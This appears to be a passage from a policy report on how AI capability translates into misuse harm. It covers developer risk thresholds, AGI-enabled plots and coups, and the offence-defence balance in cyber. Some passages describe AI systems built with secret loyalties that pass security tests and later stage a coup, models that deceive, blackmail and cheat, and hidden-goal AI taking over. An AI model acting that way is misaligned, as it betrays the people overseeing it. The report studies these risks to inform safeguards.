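| OpenAI, cyber | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or carries out a novel attack given only a broad goal |
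| Google DeepMind, biology and other mass-casualty weapons | Level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Level 1: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons | CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons |

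OpenAI's High level for cyber explicitly refers to bottlenecks, and CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, is now based on one. CB-2 was previously about significantly helping well-supported teams cause damage far beyond Covid-19. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists a change to the threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent" and calls that talent the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

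Google DeepMind's thresholds depend instead on how much expected harm a model adds, and that amount could pass the limit gradually. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

These are the main judgements that developers made between May 2025 and November 2026:

| Date | Model | The developer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
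| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | At CB-1, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High for biology, as a precaution |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below Google DeepMind's level 1 for biology |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At CB-1, below CB-2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | High for cyber and for biology |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical for cyber |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | At CB-1, below CB-2 |
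| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | At CB-1, below CB-2 |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 |

Astra is the only model in the table at a higher level. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

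Anthropic made no equivalent announcement for Mythos Preview in April, although the model did better than GPT-5.5 on the 32-step test. Two months earlier, the company had dropped cyber from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains CB-1 and CB-2. It still compares its models with a cyber standard called Tier 2, which covers fully autonomous operations that develop new methods of attack. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below Tier 2.

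Developers have found it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability without definitive evidence that it was. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even CB-1. It added that many models already gave the "significant help" that CB-2 then described, if that phrase was read literally. In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

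### Does harm jump at a threshold?

A threshold is useful even where danger rises gradually. Speed limits work this way, since a car doesn't suddenly become dangerous at the limit. Some of the companies' thresholds are plainly of this kind. In Anthropic's trials of whether Claude helped people write better protocols for biological work, participants using Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had set a threshold of 2 in advance. Nobody thinks that danger jumps between 1.97 and 2, and Anterola and colleagues warn that the difference between the two models may be noise.

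OpenAI's latest proposal would set capability limits on an even smoother scale. OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on the limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December. The main measure would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also tends to fall smoothly as models improve, so a limit on it wouldn't show where an attack starts to work.

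The test results for Mythos 5.2 look more like evidence of a bottleneck, because the model saved much more time than its predecessor, Opus 5.5, but the plans made with its help remained hard to carry out. Teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

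Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 5.5. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model had not improved on several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these weaknesses limited how far it could replace scarce experts. This is consistent with a bottleneck, but a slowly rising score on a ten-point scale could look much the same.

thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but asks what result would have put it above. He expects a step change at some point and doubts that these tests will catch it in advance. Anthropic makes a related admission about a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. It told investors that it had in the past recognised significant accelerations in its own work only after they had happened.

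### Jumps that come from the scoring

In the early 2020s, researchers reported that language models acquired some abilities abruptly as they grew, and called this pattern emergence. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how people scored the tests.

One of their examples was arithmetic. If a model gets credit only when every digit of a sum is right, its score behaves like *p*^*n*, staying near zero and then rising sharply. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give little or no credit for near misses. Changing the scoring rule even made ordinary image-recognition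 networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

Scoring an attack without partial credit is often right, though, because a gang that completes 31 of the 32 steps before the defenders throw it out can't demand a ransom. The objection is stronger where unfinished attacks also do damage. An intruder who never takes control of a network may still sell passwords found along the way, so the harm rises more gradually than the success rate.

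Schaeffer and his co-authors also give some hope of predicting a jump, because the individual steps improve before the whole chain works. But the forecast of each step's success rate has to be precise, since a rise from 98% to 99% per step raises the chance of finishing the chain from 52% to 72%.

Small numbers of trials can also create jumps. Anterola and colleagues want companies to apply stronger safeguards once a model can finish the whole 32-step attack under fixed conditions. They call the first completions a genuine change of regime and argue that a line between never and sometimes is harder to dispute than a line at, say, 5%. But a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all of ten trials about 35% of the time, so a model that scores zero may already be able to finish the attack. Their rule that the lower end of a confidence interval must be above zero doesn't help much, because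 a single success is enough to meet it.

The proposal is still useful in practice, because outsiders can check a completed attack more easily than a claim about "significant help". It is weaker as evidence that the underlying ability jumped.

### Steps that fail together

The simple formula also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, a team that is good at one kind of laboratory work is probably good at others, and a badly run network is probably weak in several places. An AI agent that misunderstands its task may go wrong at many steps as a result.

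Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time on average, but the rate is 99% for the easy half of targets and 91% for the hard half. The whole chain then succeeds 72% of the time against easy targets and 5% against hard ones, or about 39% overall. The simple formula, which uses 95% for every target, gives 19%. In the extreme case, where all the steps succeed or fail together, the chain succeeds 95% of the time, and its success rate doesn't rise steeply as the steps become more reliable.

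When successes cluster like this, attacks begin to work earlier than the formula implies, and the rise is more gradual. Anterola and colleagues ignore such links in their cyber model. In their biological model, they estimate the chance of success at each step for a given level of skill, assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. This deals with much of the problem if experts can supply the numbers.

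### From one attack to many

Harm to society can rise gradually with AI capability even if the success rate of each kind of attack rises steeply. For example, if five equally common kinds of target need chains of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 95%, 98% and 99% raises the average success rate from 13% to 27%, 49% and 66%. That is a fivefold increase overall, compared with a 21-fold increase for the 32-step chain alone. With thousands of targets and attackers of varying skill, individual thresholds would largely disappear from the total.

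Anterola and colleagues estimate, for illustration, that low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing and ordinary malware accounts for about 73% of the extra harm from AI in cybercrime. They chose the inputs themselves, so the figure is closer to an assumption than a finding. If it's roughly right, total losses could grow smoothly even if the most sophisticated intrusions became possible all at once.

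The smoothing depends on attackers reaching their thresholds at different times. If thousands of people lack the same skill and a single model supplies it, they all become capable at once. The smoothing is also little reassurance about an attack so severe that one success would outweigh everything else, because society's risk then has the same shape as the risk from that one chain.

Companies can also cause a jump by changing how they release a model. Opening a model to the public can multiply the number of potential attackers in a day without making it any more capable. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add less than $1 billion of cyber harm a year only if a company cut misuse to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. That figure also rests on their own assumptions, and they know of no system of safeguards that has been shown to achieve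 it.

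## The view that AGI changes the relation

So far, this report has described AI as help for an attacker who still has to organise the attack and do part of the work. Some researchers think this description will no longer be accurate once AI reaches AGI. They think a sub-AGI tool makes a person more effective, but AGI would give that person command of something closer to an organisation or an army. If they are right, states and large groups are a better guide than past lone attackers to the harm such a person could do.

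Amodei asks readers to imagine advising a government on the day that 50 million people as capable and fast as his "powerful AI" appear somewhere in the world. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and says one of the adviser's main worries should be who controls it.

### What a person with AGI would command

An organisation grows by recruiting, which takes a legitimate company months and exposes a criminal one to the police. Someone with AGI could add workers by running more copies of it, so the limit would be computing power. As a made-up example, suppose a copy costs $10 an hour to run and works ten times as fast as a person. A budget of $100,000 would buy 10,000 hours of running time, which would do 100,000 hours of human work, or about 50 years of work for one employee. If the price of computing fell by 90%, the same budget would buy 500 years.

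Faster thinking helps with work that has to happen in order, as when each experiment depends on the result of the last, but extra copies of the AI don't. At 10 to 100 times human speed, the range Amodei gives, a year of thinking takes between four days and five weeks. An attacker who moves that fast could finish before investigators understand what is happening, although deliveries and experiments would not speed up.

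Planning also limits what a person can do with a sub-AGI tool. The user has to divide the project into tasks, check the results and notice when the plan has stopped working, so the user's attention limits how many copies are worth running. AGI could manage the other copies itself, and the user would only have to state a goal. It could also supply judgement that the user lacks. A loner who is bad at virology may also be bad at running a project, and AGI would help with both. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a leader on diplomacy, military strategy and research.

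More workers, faster work and better planning help an attacker do known things, while research could produce new weapons that make each success more damaging. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary living things. Existing organisms might be unable to break them down, so they could spread unchecked and, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth. A report that accompanied a scientists' warning in 2024 concluded that people could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks an AI far more capable than any available when he wrote might create them much sooner. He also stresses how uncertain scientists are about whether anyone can make such organisms and what they would do.

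A person with AGI could also order it to build a better AGI. Amodei writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code and may be only one or two years from building its next generation without people. A small lead could then widen quickly. But this requires the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and enough computing power to train a successor. A customer who rents a model through a website has neither, so of all the mechanisms, this one is the hardest for a lone attacker to use and the easiest for someone who runs an AI company or a government with its own datacentres.

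### Plots without accomplices

Kelly points out that each extra person in a plot may refuse or resist. As an illustration, suppose a plot needs 50 accomplices and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so small risks of betrayal add up quickly. If AI systems do the accomplices' work, the plot no longer faces this check.

The same arithmetic limits how large a plot is worth attempting. If damage grows in proportion to the number of accomplices *n*, and any leak stops the plot, then expected damage is proportional to *n* × 0.95^*n*, which peaks at about 20 accomplices. A plot with 50 would do two and a half times as much damage if it worked, but its expected damage is only about half as high because it is much more likely to leak. An attacker with obedient AI systems doesn't face this trade-off. Expected damage could keep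 growing with the number of copies, which would change the shape of the curve as well as its height.

Copies of one model also differ from human accomplices, who each decide for themselves, because copies given the same orders tend to respond alike. If they all behave identically, and there is a 5% chance that the model would expose the plot, the chance that no copy exposes it is 95% whether the attacker runs 50 copies or 50,000. The company that hosts the model may still notice the plot, since the attacker's instructions pass through its computers, but an attacker who runs downloaded weights on private machines avoids that risk too.

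No longer needing accomplices matters most to someone who wants to take over a state. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. A coup normally needs soldiers who will follow illegal orders and officials who will keep the state running afterwards. The paper argues that a leader could replace these people with AI systems personally loyal to that leader.

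Davidson and his co-authors also worry about the people who build AI. The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots, for instance, pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few executives or officials could keep exclusive access to systems with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain enough power for a coup. They want independent auditors to check for secret loyalties, several parties to have access to the most capable systems, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from several suppliers, so that a coup would again need the help of some people who could refuse.

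Amodei makes a similar argument about dictatorships. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. Automated surveillance and weapons have no such limits. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that lead in AI, other undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies. He acknowledges that, as the head of an AI company, he finds it awkward to include them.

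In this case, the one person who could do harm with AI is a general, a president or a chief executive, who already commands thousands of people. AGI would increase this leader's power mainly by removing the need to persuade those people.

### If many people have AGI

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd considers what happens if AGI spreads. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, because the owners like power and obedience seems easier to build than good values. Obedience also lets people correct a system that has started to go wrong.

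The first owner could try to stop everyone else from building AGI, which researchers in this field call a pivotal act. Herd thinks an early AGI would have to do this by fairly conventional means, such as hacking rival projects and then watching worldwide for new ones. The owner might not dare to try, and the attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war. So AGI spreads, and it can soon improve itself. Eventually somebody tells their AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, use them to become more intelligent, and develop weapons until it can win.

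Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, played only once. They would all be better off if everyone held back, but anyone who waits risks losing everything to someone who attacks. The first to attack would probably win, and the worst person would tend to attack first, because better people hesitate to order mass destruction.

The chance of an attack therefore depends heavily on the number of owners. If each owner had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 10% with ten owners and 63% with a hundred.

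Several readers disagreed with Herd in the comments. One saw a contradiction, arguing that if the first attacker wins, the first owner of AGI could stop all the others, so a pivotal act can't be so hard. Herd accepted that a winning first attack and a pivotal act need the same capabilities. But he answered that a pivotal act can work and still be difficult and bloody, so a decent owner may put it off until someone worse attacks first. He later added that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGI spread, even at some risk. That moves the danger to a time when very few people have AGI.

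Another reader doubted that attackers would have such an advantage, because defenders can use self-improving AI and new factories too. Herd replied that the worst people would be the first to use them without restraint. He also thinks attackers have a physical advantage, since releasing a lot of energy is much easier than building something that can withstand it. He conceded that nobody really knows which side would have the advantage.

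The readers also argued about nuclear weapons, which nine states have held without a nuclear war between them. One suggested that deterrence might get stronger as more players join, because everyone else has a reason to unite against an aggressor. Herd fears that AGI could let one side win without being destroyed in return, and that it could spread far more widely than nuclear weapons have. Someone else pointed out that every AGI owner would have superhuman advice, and that a good adviser would warn that a race to strike first ends badly for everyone. Such advice would help with owners who care what happens to others.

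Herd cites Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion and stated its conditions. The conflict has to depend on a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and somebody has to be able to develop and deploy it cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks these conditions are likely to hold because the conflict will tend towards technologies with those features. The conditions are more useful than the scenario because researchers could examine them for one technology at a time. Self-copying factories that a lone owner could hide don't exist, and Herd doesn't estimate how long an AGI would need to build them.

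After the discussion, Herd still thought that the world could survive only if a handful of governments controlled AGI, and that even then it would not survive indefinitely. He hoped that the first leaders to talk to a superhuman AGI would see the danger, agree to stop AGI from spreading, and share its benefits.

### Why the AI has to obey

An AGI is useful to someone who wants to do harm only if it follows their orders. Everything above assumes that it does, even when the orders are terrible. Amodei makes this assumption openly when he discusses misuse. He supposes that the problem of AI systems with dangerous goals of their own has been solved and that the geniuses follow instructions, which makes them "a country of mercenaries".

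The assumption could fail because the system refuses. AI companies train their models to turn down harmful requests, and a model that reliably did so would not help an attacker. The assumption could also fail because the system pursues some other goal, in which case the attacker has released something dangerous without controlling it. Solving this second problem can make misuse easier, because an AGI that perfectly obeys its owner will also obey when the owner wants to harm people.

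One of Herd's readers replied that if an AGI follows instructions, someone can tell it to do the right thing, so the task is to form a coalition that gives that order. But somebody else can give their own copy a different order. Another reader noted that people can easily retrain an openly available model to drop its values and obey, without making it much less capable. If this stays true, refusal protects the public only while companies keep the weights of their most capable models private. Amodei adds that users can trick any model into ignoring its training, so Anthropic also runs a separate program that blocks answers related to biological weapons.

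A plotter also has to trust the AI. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who seizes power with AI makes it very easy for a system with hidden goals to take over, because the plotter can't easily use people to keep the AI in check while doing so. Amodei describes AI systems as unpredictable and hard to control, and reports that researchers have seen them deceive, blackmail and cheat. This risk might deter a cautious dictator, but it might not deter a desperate one, and someone who wants destruction for its own sake has little to lose.

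### What one person can already direct

Software shows how far one person can replace a team, because the work needs no materials or laboratory. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. In 2026 he used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising the work. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he did much of the work with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

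The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main stages. Sumner had 64 copies of Claude working in parallel, in four groups of 16. They rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, roughly 4,200 lines per copy per day. Each change had to pass two hostile reviews. At first the new code would not compile into a working program. Claude fixed about 1,600 errors in around 12 hours.

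The new version appears to work. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files in the installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

AI can already work quickly and in multiple copies, but Sumner still did most of the planning for the port. He banned slow commands that were holding up the work and divided the work differently when it went too slowly. He also knew the program better than almost anyone. The copies could see from the old version exactly what the new one had to do, and nobody was trying to stop them. An attacker usually has no existing version to work from and faces people who fight back, so the port is better evidence of what AI lets an expert do in a well-defined job than of what it would let Amodei's loner do.

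METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more general measure called the time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

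METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it has, so we can't tell from them how far past that point the best models are. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Sixteen hours is two working days, while an organisation can keep a project going for months. Succeeding at each task half the time isn't enough for a project that long. Even a plot of five such tasks in a row would work only about 3% of the time, if the model had one attempt at each and no one corrected its mistakes.

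AI agents still need human help with research. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that ran for four to eight hours had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from two pieces of unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. This matters for new weapons as well as self-improvement, because both require someone to tell a promising result from a worthless one.

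### Costs, factories and gradual automation

Even with AGI, few people could afford to run an army of copies. Running millions of them takes a huge datacentre, which is expensive and hard to hide, and Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He also distinguishes people who rent a few copies from someone who owns them all, and the claim that AGI gives one person an army applies mainly to the owners.

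High computing costs offer limited protection, because they may fall and an attacker could steal access. Insiders are a bigger gap in this protection because they don't need to pay. Amodei suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Someone renting computing power may also need only a few copies of the AI to make a weapon that spreads by itself. For that kind of attack, a small team of excellent scientists could be as dangerous as an army.

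Rivals with equally capable systems could also resist. Amodei agrees that this is the main defence, but worries that self-improving AI could let whoever is ahead extend their lead, and that citizens would have no comparable AI to use against their own government. He doesn't count on nuclear deterrence either, because powerful AI might be able to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He isn't sure that any of this is feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rule it out.

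Factories and armies take time to build, however fast the planning is. Someone who starts with a laptop and an AGI has no drones, and buying thousands of them would attract attention. Amodei replies that AI could take control of existing robots and that people often work for someone they have never met. In the second case the person would still need accomplices, though they may not know what they are helping with. The objection that forces take time to build is weaker against the argument about coups, because a leader could use an army the state has already automated. How soon one person could seize power this way therefore depends on how much of their forces governments automate, as well as on how capable AI becomes.

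The last objection is that automation happens task by task, so no one suddenly gains the equivalent of a large workforce. Amodei describes how machines took over one part of farming after another, and even when they did 90% of the work, people could produce ten times as much by concentrating on the remaining 10%. Amdahl's law applies again here. If AI does a share *s* of the work at negligible cost, a person's output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The table applies this formula to a plot that once took 50 accomplices, each with the same 5% chance of exposing it.

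| Share of the work AI does | Output per person | Accomplices needed | Chance the plot stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1× | 50 | 8% |
| 50% | 2× | 25 | 28% |
| 90% | 10× | 5 | 77% |
| 98% | 50× | 1 | 95% |
| 100% | limited by computing power | 0 | no accomplice to expose it |

Output per person in the table rises faster and faster towards the end, though without a single jump. Going from 90% to 98% multiplies it by five, as much as going from 50% to 90%. If some physical work remains that AI can't do, it caps the rise. Amodei expects AI to take over tasks far faster than farm machinery did, so even a gradual, task-by-task change could take only a few years.

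Secrecy, by contrast, improves mostly before AI does 90% of the work, as the plot shrinks from 50 accomplices to five. On these invented figures, plots become much harder to discover well before any system counts as AGI.

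## The view that harm depends on the gap between attacker and defender

On this view, the harm attackers can do with AI depends on how far they are ahead of the people they attack, who can use AI too. An AI's absolute capability is therefore the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a system can find nearly every flaw in the software that banks run. If only one thief has it, the thief can probably break into any bank. But if the banks had it first and fixed the flaws it found, a thief with the same system would find almost nothing to exploit.

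On this view, another explanation for why cybercrime stayed a small share of the internet economy as computing got cheaper is that defenders bought the same cheap computers.

Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. The idea comes from the study of war, where a rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times as many soldiers as the defender at the point of attack to break through.

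### When both sides improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between attackers and defenders often shifts even when both double their efforts. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border is nearly useless because the attacker can go round it, so doubling the budget to cover the whole border much more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border in 1940, partly because of the cost, and Germany's plan exploited the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have defended itself better.

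Garfinkel and Dafoe write the attacker's expected success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*. They increase both investments while keeping the ratio of *A* to *D* fixed. In their models of ground invasions and of some cyberattacks, the attacker's expected success first rises and later falls, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

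The cyber model is about zero days, flaws in software that its developers and users don't know about. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, for example, exploited four of them in Windows. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, one unit of effort finds one flaw, and the two sides search independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so for efforts of up to *N* units:

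> expected number of usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are 10 flaws and the attacker and defender each put in one unit of effort, the attacker expects to hold 0.9 usable flaws. With five units each, the number rises to 2.5. With nine it falls back to 0.9, and with 10 it is zero because the defender has found every flaw. The model applies to AI because Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as extra effort on both sides.

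A small variation gives the chance that the attacker holds at least one usable flaw, which is often all an attack needs. As an invented illustration, suppose a system has 10 flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability *x*. The defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker then holds a particular usable flaw with probability *x*(1 − *x*), and the chance of holding at least one is

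> 1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))^10

| Chance of finding each flaw (*x*) | Attacker's chance if only the attacker has the tool | Attacker's chance if both sides have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 65% | 61% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 94% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

Giving the defender the same tool removes most of the danger if the tool is excellent, but makes almost no difference if it is poor, because two people who each find one flaw in a hundred rarely find the same one. When both sides have it, the attacker has the same chance of success with a tool that finds 1% of flaws as with one that finds 99%, so we can't tell how much harm to expect from how good the tool is. This is the only one of the four views that predicts harm can fall as capability grows.

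The effect of the gap is clearest when the attacker's tool stays the same. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender finds 50%, the attacker has a 99.7% chance of finding one the defender missed. That chance falls to 61% if the defender finds 90%, and to about 9% if the defender finds 99%.

### What the fall depends on

The good news in the bottom row of the table requires equal access, fast patching and a limited number of flaws.

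A defender who has found a flaw is still exposed until users install the fix. If both sides find 99% of the 10 flaws, but the defender fixes only 80% of its discoveries in time, the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is about 90%, compared with 9.5% if the defender fixes them all in time. The delay removes nearly all the benefit of the better tool.

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, researchers tested this in October 2026 by giving GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. The attacker could therefore start from a flaw that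 the defender had already found, whereas the attacker in the illustration has to find one that the defender missed.

The number of flaws matters just as much. If the system had 1,000 flaws and both sides found 99% of them, the attacker would still expect to have about 10 that the defender had missed. The attacker's chance of having even one would fall to about 10% only if both sides found 99.99%. New code also adds flaws, though Garfinkel and Dafoe assume for simplicity that none appear during the period they model. They conclude that defenders clearly win in the long run only if they can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

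Another of their assumptions, that the two searches are independent, makes the illustration too pessimistic. Attackers and defenders who use similar AI systems may find similar flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this helps the defender, who can fix the flaws that both sides find. For this reason, they call the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in most large programs, so it is hard to say whether today's tools are on the rising or the falling part of the curve.

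### How capabilities spread

Attackers and defenders seldom get a new capability at the same time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain who gets it first. Training an AI model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper as chips improve and algorithms need less computation. Training a model to classify images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

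Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that each developer can get better performance for the same money. The developer with the largest budget is the first to reach the performance a given capability requires. Smaller companies follow, and eventually individuals can afford it too. By then the leading developer has reached a higher level of performance.

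If the leading developers help defenders, this order of events lets defenders search for flaws with a better model than attackers have and fix them before attackers can find them with weaker models. But the lead helps only if developers notice what their models can do, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after a wide release. The lead can also shrink where further improvement stops being useful. Once a model can find essentially every flaw in a program, a better model adds almost nothing, and smaller developers catch up. The leaders may still be able to run more copies, but the outcome then depends largely on whether attack or defence is easier with equal tools.

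Biology may not follow this order, because some specialised biological models take little computing power to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power needed to train GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI developed in the same year. A small group might therefore develop a dangerous biological tool before the largest companies do.

Attackers rarely need to train a model themselves. They can rent one from a company, download one whose weights the developer has published, or steal the weights of a private one. A developer can't take back published weights. Publication or theft can also give attackers a model years before training costs fall enough for them to afford to train one themselves.

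### The lag between private and open models

How long defenders have before a capability is freely available therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the best private ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimated the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, including the one with 32 steps, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

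In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. It had found an average lag of four months in general capability since January. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean that the lag in cyber skills has started to grow again.

Several other findings suggest that open models are further behind than the shorter estimates imply. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest private American models. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a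 wide margin*, an article in The Decoder, describes a later joint test by the British and American institutes in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

The gap in capability also depends on how fast the best private models improve. If they improve twice as fast, a six-month lag covers twice as much progress. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the open models it tested in July matched only systems from before those jumps. Attackers who depended on open models might therefore have been unusually far behind for a while. On this view, that is reassuring if defenders were using the newer models.

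Developers can lengthen the lag by restricting who can use a new model. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But defenders have less time than the lag if criminals can misuse a private model before an open one catches up.

### Using the lag to prepare

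In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer", a limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

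Toner accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier but doubts that governments can restrict access indefinitely. They can regulate the most capable models by focusing on a few enormous datacentres, but restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen, means covering more and more machines as that ability requires less computing power. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with large enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. By August 2025, Epoch AI had found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI performance of a year or less before.

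She would therefore use the delay to reduce the damage attackers can do. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping operators of power grids and similar services rework their security, building the newest models into widely used defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning for recovery. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

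Whether the lag gives defenders enough time depends on how fast they work. A hypothetical software company that needs two months to protect its users would be ready in time whether the lag is ten months or four. A hypothetical water utility that needs 18 months to replace its control systems would be exposed for eight months if the lag is ten months, and for 14 if it is four. A shorter lag therefore hurts the slowest defenders most.

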